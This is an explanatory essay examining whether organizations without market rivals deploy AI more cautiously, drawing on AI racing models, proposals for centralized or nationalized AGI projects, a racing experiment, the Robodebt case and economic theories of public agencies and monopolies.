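# Do organizations without market competition deploy AI more cautiously?

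## The assumption and how caution can be measured

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how carefully they deploy it, that is, put it to use on real people or real decisions. Many writers on AI risk blame carelessness on market competition, in which an organization loses customers, revenue or investors if others serve them better or sooner. Some of them conclude that giving the work to a government agency, a monopoly or a single public project should ease the pressure to hurry. The idea matters for welfare agencies that automate their decisions, hospitals that buy diagnostic software, and companies that train the most capable models.

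### Why rivals might make an organization careless

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that responsible development costs money, for data, testing and research into social effects, and takes time. The delay matters if the first company to market gains something that latecomers cannot easily win back, such as patents, scarce staff and hardware, or customers reluctant to switch. If one company cuts its testing to go faster, its chance of finishing first rises and everyone else's falls, which gives the others a reason to cut too. They all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products than any of them wanted.

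In its strongest form, the assumption is that an organization without rivals loses little by waiting. It can test for another three months, start with a small group of users, or withdraw a system that performs badly, and no competitor will take its customers in the meantime.

Askell and colleagues come close to saying this. They expect that a company sure of being first would invest in making its system safe, but only as far as regulators, liability law and the market rewarded it for doing so. They add in a note that the market's share of that reward would shrink, though not to zero, if the company could permanently shut out later competitors. Removing rivals therefore removes one reason to hurry without supplying a reason to be careful, and much of the dispute is about where that reason would come from.

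The argument has other weaknesses, several of which Askell and colleagues point out. Being first may not be an advantage, since companies that enter a market second often do better. Customers who can judge safety will pay for it, so competition can make caution profitable. Drug companies compete fiercely on time to market but rarely race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, lawsuits and buyers have made failures expensive. Grey and Segerie (2025) accept that explanation in *The AI Risk Spectrum* but find such checks far weaker for AI. They also list indifference as a cause of harm separate from racing. Their examples include tobacco companies that kept marketing cigarettes after their own research had shown the danger, which a monopoly could also have done.

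### Who relies on the assumption

Writers on AI races use this assumption most directly, and some extend it from companies to states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats either market competition or an arms race as enough to make programmers loosen restraints. On this account, officials in such a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system to avoid falling behind a rival power. This weakens the case for removing market competition as a remedy, because a government project can have a rival too.

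Proposals for a single project depend more heavily on the assumption. *An international project to develop AGI*, from the research organization Forethought, is a detailed example. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Member countries would agree to ban the largest training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and a decision to deploy a model would need a two-thirds majority. One of the main proposed benefits is "breathing space". With no competitor close behind, the project could slow down, or pause for a few months at a time, while AI capabilities were growing fastest. In a footnote, however, the author concedes growing doubts about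 the whole idea, partly because it now seems more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more sceptical. It agrees that merging the Western projects would reduce racing between them, but "maybe not a lot". Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several projects down without merging them. A merger would also remove rival companies' reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If the government justified the merger as a way to reach AGI before China, stopping at the crucial moment might become politically harder, even with a longer lead. The paper's tentative best guess is that centralizing would do net harm, mainly because it concentrates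 power.

A third group wants public ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded both companies, but market incentives then took over. If the two fail financially, Schneier and Sanders want the government to run their research as national laboratories under congressional oversight and their computing as a utility. Public managers could then size training runs by cost and public benefit, whereas the companies now run competing ones to impress investors. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, supports the same policy for a different reason, that oligarchs should not control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer objects to such proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control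 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety.

### Ownership is one question and competition another

Calling an organization "public" conflates its ownership with the competition it faces. Ownership determines who controls the organization and keeps any surplus, whether that is the state, a nonprofit or investors. Competition depends on how many other providers could take its users. For users, this means exit, the ability to switch to another provider. Ownership and competition vary independently, and there are everyday examples of every combination.

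| Owner | Many rivals | Few rivals | No rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A public university recruiting students | A public hospital with one or two private hospitals nearby | A welfare agency |
| Nonprofit | A charity running nursing homes in a big city | A nonprofit hospital in a town with two hospitals | The United Network for Organ Sharing, which for decades alone ran the US organ transplant network |
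| For-profit | A company selling accounting software | Airbus and Boeing, in large passenger jets | A private water company in England, whose household customers cannot switch |

The assumption is about competition, whereas Schneier and Sanders, and Ackerman, argue mostly about ownership. A nationalized OpenAI would still compete with Google, and with Chinese developers after that, unless the government also closed the market.

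Among AI developers, form of ownership and competitive pressure are only loosely tied. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all promise to benefit humanity. All three sell competing products. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which has investors, has tried to change the competitive pressure it faces without changing its form of ownership. It plans a single product, has no product cycles in the meantime, and describes its safety work as insulated from short-term commercial pressures. LawZero, a research organization led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chose to be a nonprofit to escape both market and government pressures, which it considers risks to safety.

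State projects can have rivals too. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes this line as a sign of where government interest might lead. Such a program would have no market competitors but would still have strong reason to hurry. "Non-market pressure" is the best term for a push for speed or savings that comes from rival states, budgets, politics or careers. A fair test of the assumption has to include checking for this pressure wherever market competition is missing.

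### Three measures of caution

Caution here means care in deployment, which can be observed through testing before use, monitoring during use, and readiness to stop when warned. Askell and colleagues include similar practices in their account of responsible development, such as being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. In 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires all three from federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

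Before deployment, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in the real world. If the vendor will not give it access to the model, the agency must test it another way, such as by querying the service and studying its answers. During use, the agency must keep testing and have people review the system periodically to catch changes in the software, data or setting. If a use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it.

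An outsider can look for evidence of all three. The date of a test report can be compared with the launch date. Some hospitals can show a local evaluation, which is a check of a model on their own patients' data, while others have only the vendor's figures. Readiness to stop is the hardest to observe in advance because every organization claims it. Afterwards, one can measure the time to stop, which runs from the first documented warning about a system to the end of the harmful use. This standard is more demanding than OMB's, because a system can meet every procedural requirement and still do damage that someone has reported.

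A written rule is also weaker evidence of caution than a record of a completed test. OMB exempts small pilot programs, and it lets an agency's Chief AI Officer waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Although these agencies don't compete for customers, the officer who can excuse them from testing is also responsible for promoting AI adoption across the agency.

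The list leaves out slow adoption because an organization can start late for reasons other than caution, such as having no money, no technical staff or a purchasing process that takes four years. Askell and colleagues list purely commercial reasons to let someone else go first, since the latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the regulations to settle. Forethought expects a centralized AGI project to be more bureaucratic, which might slow it down without making it safer. A benefits office that buys software ten years after the banks did, then switches it on nationwide without a trial, is both slow and careless. Waiting is evidence of caution only when the organization uses the time to find out whether the system is safe.

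### Fixed rules and machine learning

Two of the best-known failures of automation in government are Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients, and MiDAS, a Michigan system that accused unemployment claimants of fraud. Both largely applied fixed rules written by people, whereas machine learning systems derive their rules from data.

Robodebt clearly used fixed rules rather than AI. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission, which described a rigid "system of business rules" that could take only the actions its designers had defined. Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023) in Adelaide, insisted that the scheme used no AI, only human decisions that automation had magnified. The government had hoped to use AI. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, it consulted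 Data61, the data science arm of the national research agency, which warned that the data might not be good enough. The scheme then went ahead with fixed rules.

Definitions of AI differ on whether they include such systems. OMB excludes software that follows only human-defined rules, so Robodebt would have fallen outside its testing requirements. *The Automated Welfare State*, a scholarly chapter on social services, treats automated decision-making as a subset of AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decision-making is older than AI and includes software that only calculates a payment from a formula. The label matters less than which lessons from one kind of system apply to the other.

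Much does carry over, because managers and ministers decide whether to run a trial, whether to believe a complaint and when to switch a system off, however the software works. Allens Hub (2023) took this view in an expert submission to the royal commission. It argued that its criteria for trustworthy automation would have prevented Robodebt's harms, and that its recommendations could guide other countries exploring AI in welfare.

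The technical lessons from cases like Robodebt apply less well to trained models. A lawyer can read a written rule and see that it is unlawful before anyone runs it, but a trained model's mistakes come to light through tests on data. Those mistakes may affect one group more than another, and they can grow as the population changes. These cases are therefore good evidence about how an organization treats a warning, but poor evidence about whether it could have detected a subtler fault. An agency that overlooks a flaw in a written rule seems unlikely to catch one in a model, but the cases cannot confirm that inference.

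The assumption would gain support if, among comparable organizations with similar systems and stakes, those with fewer rivals tested more before use, monitored more closely and stopped sooner after a warning. The evidence would be stronger still if the same organization became less careful once rivals appeared. Evidence against the assumption would include organizations without rivals that skipped tests and ignored warnings for years, especially under pressure from budgets or political deadlines, and comparisons in which the number of rivals made no difference. A single bad case can disprove the strong claim that freedom from competition is enough to produce care. The weaker claim, that it helps on average, can be tested only by comparing organizations, since even many individual failures wouldn't disprove it. Comparing public with private bodies is useful only if they also differ in how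 much competition they face. Adopting AI late is not evidence for or against the assumption.

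## Models and a laboratory test of racing between developers

Formal models make the argument about rivalry precise. They show which assumptions lead to carelessness and whether any of it would remain without rivals, but they cannot show how real companies or agencies behave.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later writers have started from, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so the chance of disaster is 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

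A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team then wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, written Δ:

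s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, and team A has a capability of 0.9 while team B has 0.6. A's lead is 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. B could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would then have just under a 30% chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of just under 0.3. Letting A win gives B a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3, so B gains nothing by cutting its safety.

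If A raised its safety to 0.8, B could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to B, compared with 0.4 for letting A win, so B would overtake. That prospect keeps A from being more careful. If B were a closer rival, with a capability of 0.8, A would cut its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. With n teams, and μ no greater than e, the average chance of disaster is

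1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

If μ and e both equal 1, the chance is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers these figures to 42%, 53% and 67%. The formula gains an extra term here because μ exceeds e.

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

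A team with no rivals would be perfectly safe under these rules. It wins whatever it does, so its payoff is s, and it sets s to 1. But this result follows from the assumption that precautions harm a team only by setting it back in the race. They use no budget, and there is no penalty for finishing late. Armstrong and colleagues were studying how races go wrong, and their model is not evidence that a lone developer would be careful.

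The stakes matter as well as the number of rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement under which the winner gives away part of its profits. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. In the example of A and B, suppose both teams pledge half the prize to causes that they value at 80% of keeping the money. The effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. That is less than A's lead of 0.3, so A can choose complete safety even though B is still competing.

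### Racing at a loss, and racing by preference

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely. If there are more than a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

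*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result, a "suicide region" in which rivals deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a loss. It applies the reasoning to nations as well as firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers can make the race safer in some circumstances, and that a cautious public project can too. UChicago Harris describes this project as "designed to prioritize safety rather than speed". The researchers therefore assume that the project is cautious, and their analysis doesn't show whether a real public project would be.

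Rivalry can also slow deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy too early when being first is an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Waiting for this reason is not necessarily caution. A monopolist has no rival to learn from and would have to run its own trials.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. Each firm in their model chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed, g. Whenever the leading firm's capability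 is above the threshold, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

What the firms do depends on the hazard, which is the risk of disaster per unit of time that they run by racing:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
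- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9. Two level firms would then each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if both paced and about 0.34 if both raced. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down earns 0.340 if it slows down for a while, compared with 0.345 if it races. Both firms may therefore keep racing even though each would prefer that both slow down, which is what people usually have in mind when they blame competition.

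Firms race for a different reason when the hazard is low. Two firms that both race then earn more than two that both pace, because growth is worth more to their owners than the profits they expect to lose in a disaster. A merged company choosing between those options would therefore race too. Fudenberg and Koh count only those lost profits, and they note that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they also cared about harm to others.

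Impatience also makes racing more attractive, because the worst dangers of a race come later. This presumably applies as much to an official who expects to change jobs within a year as to a company. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms hide new models until release, pacing at intermediate levels of hazard lasts only when the delay before release is short. With a longer delay, a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a large lead before its rival notices.

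### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of competition on speed. His model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. More capable AI is more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up each month and makes every later stage less dangerous. In the main version of the model, going slower therefore reduces the total risk.

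Gan asks how large a reduction in risk a lab would want before it accepted another month of delay. He calls this the lab's hurdle. With N labs, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, the 0.25% by which a payoff loses value if it comes a month later. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all the labs to maximize their joint payoff, the hurdle is just r. A lab that chooses for itself also ignores most of the danger it creates, because an accident at any lab would ruin all three, but each counts only its own third of the loss. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it triples the hurdle to 0.75%.

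The rest of the racing hurdle comes from the contest for customers and market leadership, because arriving sooner improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. The prize's share of the industry's final value, π, is one half, and κ, which measures how much each month's head start matters, is 7.5% a month. The contest therefore adds 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percentage points, which brings the hurdle to about 8.3% a month.

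| Case in Gan's model | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest explains more of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it before the other force. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the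 danger will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including a better chance of winning the prize.

Gan also reports a version in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. There, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, an average of 44%. In that version the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does, and it does not depend on market competition. If three state laboratories did not compete for customers, each would still ignore the losses it might cause the other two, a problem that a single laboratory would not have.

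Gan rightly calls the calibration illustrative. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research, and adjusts the strength of the contest until the model produces that share. The contest's large part in the hurdle is therefore whatever discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. The calibration shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs raced that fast, but it is not evidence that the contest makes real labs do so.

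The model also fails to reproduce the assumed speed, however strong the contest, if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. It fails too if racing carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, because discounting and the hazard externality then push labs beyond that speed even without a prize for coming first. The model leaves out revenue from customers during takeoff and does not let labs change their pace partway through.

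Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, labs would respond by putting 75% of their computing into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule.

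Restraint by a single lab also achieves little in this model. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect competitors to slow down if one lab credibly commits to doing so.

In Gan's model, all three labs remain rivals under both the common rule and a complete form of open source, in which they immediately share everything they learn about making models more capable. Complete open source slows the labs to the same pace as the common rule, because no lab can get ahead and each bears the full danger of its own research. A slow takeoff therefore doesn't require a monopoly in this model.

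### How much pressure a lone project could bear

None of these models includes non-market pressure, such as a budget deadline or an impatient minister. Gan's figures do allow a rough estimate of how strong that pressure would have to be to cancel the benefit of having no rivals. The estimate below is an inference from Gan's model, not one of his results.

Discounting in the model reduces a lab's payoff by 0.25% for each month of delay. A political or budgetary cost of delay can enter in the same way. It might represent a steady monthly chance that the government cancels the project before it finishes. A lone project faces no contest and bears all the danger it creates, so its hurdle is the discount rate plus this extra cost. To bring the hurdle up to the racing level of 8.3%, the extra cost has to be about 8% a month. Smaller costs have smaller effects:

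| Extra cost of delay per month | Chance of cancellation within a year, if that is the cost | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 69 months | 6% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.5% | 26% | 37 months | 33% |
| 8% | 62% | 18 months | 75% |

Few public projects face a 62% chance of cancellation every year, so on these figures a monopoly would usually be slower and safer than three racing labs. But even pressure too weak to make the monopoly move as fast as the racing labs can do considerable harm. Pressure equal to 2.5% a month makes catastrophe more than five times as likely as it would be with no pressure.

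The answer depends on how the government organizes the work. With three separate public labs and no prize for coming first, a cost of about 2.5% a month for each lab, or (8.3 − 0.75)/3, would be enough to restore racing speed. The 8% figure also assumes that one project is as dangerous as three labs together. If a single project were only a third as dangerous, 2.5% would again be enough, though the resulting risk would be lower.

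How dangerous the project's leaders believe the work to be matters even more. If they put the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 25%, an extra cost of only about 1.5% a month would be enough to make a lone project go that fast. At 10%, about 0.4% would be enough. However, Gan counts only the developer's own losses in a catastrophe, and a government that also gave weight to the harm to its citizens would need a higher extra cost before it went that fast. Real deadlines also tend to impose their costs all at once rather than at a steady monthly rate, and whether budget cycles or elections impose costs of this size is an empirical question.

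### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone farthest won 100 units of the game's currency, worth £2.

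Unsafe development also earned more in each round. Playing unsafe earned 2.4 units against 1 for playing safe if the rival played safe, and 2 against 0.6 if the rival played unsafe. But the winner, and only the winner, risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

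The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. On average, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after early results differed from their original model's predictions.

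A further search for patterns found that the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had done so in the round before. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another. But each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so this association doesn't establish that one move caused the next.

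The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). When a player had just played unsafe and the rival had played safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe development again. Since Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, it is better to treat the result as a hypothesis for another experiment.

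Another difference is that a setback in the game harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the models harms every developer.

Every participant in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a rival, which is its main limitation as a test of whether competition causes carelessness. The three groups differed only in the level of risk, so the experiment cannot show how people behave without a rival. Unsafe development paid more in every round whatever the rival did, and some players might have chosen it for that reason alone. To separate that motive from the effect of competition, an experimenter would need another group who played alone, with the same rewards for speed and the same risk of a setback.

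## What theory says about organizations that have no rivals

In the racing models, a developer without rivals is careful because it has no reason to hurry. Economists and political scientists who study monopolies and public agencies usually start with the people inside them, who may have their own reasons to save money, launch early or keep quiet about a fault. Some of their theories support the assumption that such organizations are careful, but in most of them, care depends on something other than the number of rivals.

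### Savings that a contract cannot rule out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. The answer depends on what a contract can cover. An agency that buys an AI system to assess benefit claims can specify how fast the system must work and how often it may be offline, but would struggle to specify how carefully it must handle an unusual claim. The system's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

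In their model, the manager of a service can work on cutting costs, which lowers quality, or on improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without approval and keeps the whole saving. The owner has to negotiate with the government to get paid for an improvement, and gets half its value. A public manager needs approval for either kind of change and gets at most half the net benefit. The share is smaller if the government could carry out the idea under a different manager.

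Suppose the manager of the claims system has two ideas (the figures here are invented). Ending human review of difficult cases would save $10 million, do $9 million of harm to claimants and take effort that the manager values at $2 million. Building a better testing tool would be worth $6 million and take the same effort. On net, society would lose $1 million from the first idea and gain $4 million from the second.

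| Who runs the system | Manager's gain from ending review | Manager's gain from building the tool | What happens | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contractor | 10 − 2 = $8 million | 3 − 2 = $1 million | Both | $3 million |
| Public manager, impossible to replace | 0.5 − 2 = −$1.5 million | 3 − 2 = $1 million | Tool only | $4 million |
| Public manager, half of whose ideas' value would survive a replacement | 0.25 − 2 = −$1.75 million | 1.5 − 2 = −$0.5 million | Neither | Zero |

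Neither public manager ends the review, which fits the assumption. But the replaceable manager avoids this harmful saving only by changing nothing, and so doesn't build the testing tool either. Because testing also takes effort, an agency with weak incentives can avoid reckless savings and still lack good tests.

Hart and colleagues think that public ownership is probably better for prisons, where contracts specify little about the quality of guards or the use of force. In a Tennessee comparison they cite, a private prison reported 214 injuries over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's evaluators played down the gap because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently, and three prisons are too few to settle the matter. Hart and colleagues favor private suppliers for weapons, because a government can write performance requirements into the contract.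 By the same reasoning, a private supplier of AI is less of a concern if the buyer can specify an error rate and check it.

None of the managers in the table has a competitor, so the differences between them come entirely from ownership. Adding competition to the model, as Hart and colleagues do, improves the outcome. If claimants could judge the quality of the service and go elsewhere, ending the review would lose the contractor $9 million in revenue, so it would keep the review. It would also receive the full value of the testing tool. This part of the theory contradicts the assumption that organizations without competitors are more cautious, at least where users can recognize poor quality. Hart and colleagues doubt that hospital patients can, and a patient is even less likely to know whether a hospital tested the software that read a scan.

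The public manager's restraint also depends on the official who approves the changes. Hart and colleagues begin by assuming that this official cares about everyone affected. If a minister instead counted the $10 million saving and ignored the harm, even the replaceable manager would expect a $2.5 million share for $2 million of effort, and the review would end.

Officials can fail as supervisors too. The US immigration service hired a company called ESMOR to run a detention center in New Jersey, where a riot broke out in 1995. ESMOR had understaffed the center and broken its promises on training. Hart and colleagues conclude from the immigration service's own report that the service had not done all it could to enforce the contract.

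### People who cannot leave

A minister might ignore harm because the people who suffer it have nowhere else to go. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways an organization learns that its service has got worse. Some customers leave, which he called exit, and the lost revenue gets the managers' attention. Others stay and complain, which he called voice. When an organization has no rivals, its managers learn of the decline only through complaints.

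A welfare agency's mistakes can even look like savings. Unless someone appeals, an agency that wrongly refuses a claim spends less than it would have, while a shop that wrongly turns away a customer loses a sale.

Complaining takes time, knowledge and some confidence that it will work. A person who receives an unexplained debt notice may not know that software produced it or that thousands of others have received one. If each person complains alone, the agency can treat one fault in the system as many separate disputes. The theory of exit and voice therefore predicts that an organization will be slow to stop a faulty system when the people affected are poor, scattered or afraid of the organization. Captive users with lawyers, a union or a sympathetic member of parliament should get a faster response.

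Hirschman argued that competition can make an organization less responsive to its customers. Nigeria's state railway served its customers badly even though trucks competed for its freight. The customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and the railway could rely on the treasury to cover its losses. If those customers had been unable to leave, they might have fought for a better railway. An organization with no rivals could be more responsive than one with a few, if its most demanding users had to stay. A monopoly water supplier, for example, serves a city's judges and journalists along with everyone else.

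### Measured savings and unmeasured errors

An organization that wants accuracy may still reward savings instead, because savings are easier to measure than mistakes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes people work harder at it and spend less time on the others. Critics of paying teachers by test scores make this argument when they predict that teachers will neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

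A hypothetical welfare agency's data team works 40 hours a week on software for finding overpayments. Each hour spent extending the software produces ten more repayment demands, for $1,000 each. Without checking, 60% of the demands are correct. Each hour of checking raises that share by two percentage points, so 20 hours make every demand correct. A correct demand is worth $1,000 to the public, while a mistaken one does $1,500 of harm, including the cost of correcting it.

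| Hours checking | Hours extending | Demands sent | Share correct | Recorded savings | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 100% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 80% | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| 0 | 40 | 400 | 60% | $400,000 | Zero |

The even split is best for the public. On a fixed salary, the team has no reason to prefer one task to the other and will divide its time as the agency asks. If the agency adds a bonus of just 1% of recorded savings, the team earns an extra $2,000 a week from the even split and $4,000 from doing no checking, which doubles recorded savings but makes the work worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that the best contract contains no bonus if the unmeasured task is essential and takes time from the measured one.

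Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory partly supports the assumption that organizations without competitors deploy AI more cautiously. Employees tend to have weaker financial incentives than independent businesses do. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast food, where franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no performance pay. A civil servant on a fixed salary is like the restaurant manager and has little to gain from skipping a check on an AI system.

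That protection disappears if the agency has to meet a savings target and its managers' standing depends on the result. A company competing for customers has the same problem when it rewards sales and cannot measure safety. The theory therefore predicts that an organization will do less checking after it starts rewarding savings or speed, whether or not it has rivals.

The effect is weaker if work on one task makes the other easier. Automated tests, for instance, can make software quicker to extend as well as safer, which would give a team rewarded for output a reason to write them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. In the example, the agency could pay a bonus to the engineers who extend the software and a flat salary to separate testers who can block a release.

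### Pleasing the people who promote

Rewards need not be money. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the motive to impress whoever will decide on one's next job. Those people can't see everything an official does, so visible results count most. They can easily see that an AI system launched on the promised date, but the wrongful accusations that another three months of testing would have prevented never appear in anyone's record.

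The motive is stronger when a manager expects to move before a system's faults come to light. If the faults take three years to appear and the manager leaves after two, the manager gets the credit for the launch and a successor gets the complaints. This can happen in a company as easily as in a ministry, but a company in a competitive market may start losing customers before the manager leaves, which gives its owners a reason to look more closely. Whether promotion systems make officials hurry is an empirical question, as is the effect of deadlines.

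Career concerns can also make officials do too little. *The economics of career concerns, part II* applies a multitask model to government agencies and finds that having multiple missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing. A welfare agency, for example, is supposed to pay people correctly, catch fraud and hold down spending. If total payments fall, an outsider can't easily tell whether staff have become better at finding fraud or worse at recognizing valid claims, so careful work does little for their reputations.

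In the same model, professionalization is a possible remedy because it gives an agency a sense of mission. A statistician who wants the respect of other statisticians has a career reason to publish a proper test, even if the minister would rather not see one. If staff act on such career concerns, an organization without rivals should be about as careful as the people who judge its staff want it to be. Some of those people may dislike caution because its costs are visible, as when a public utility has to raise bills to pay for safety work.

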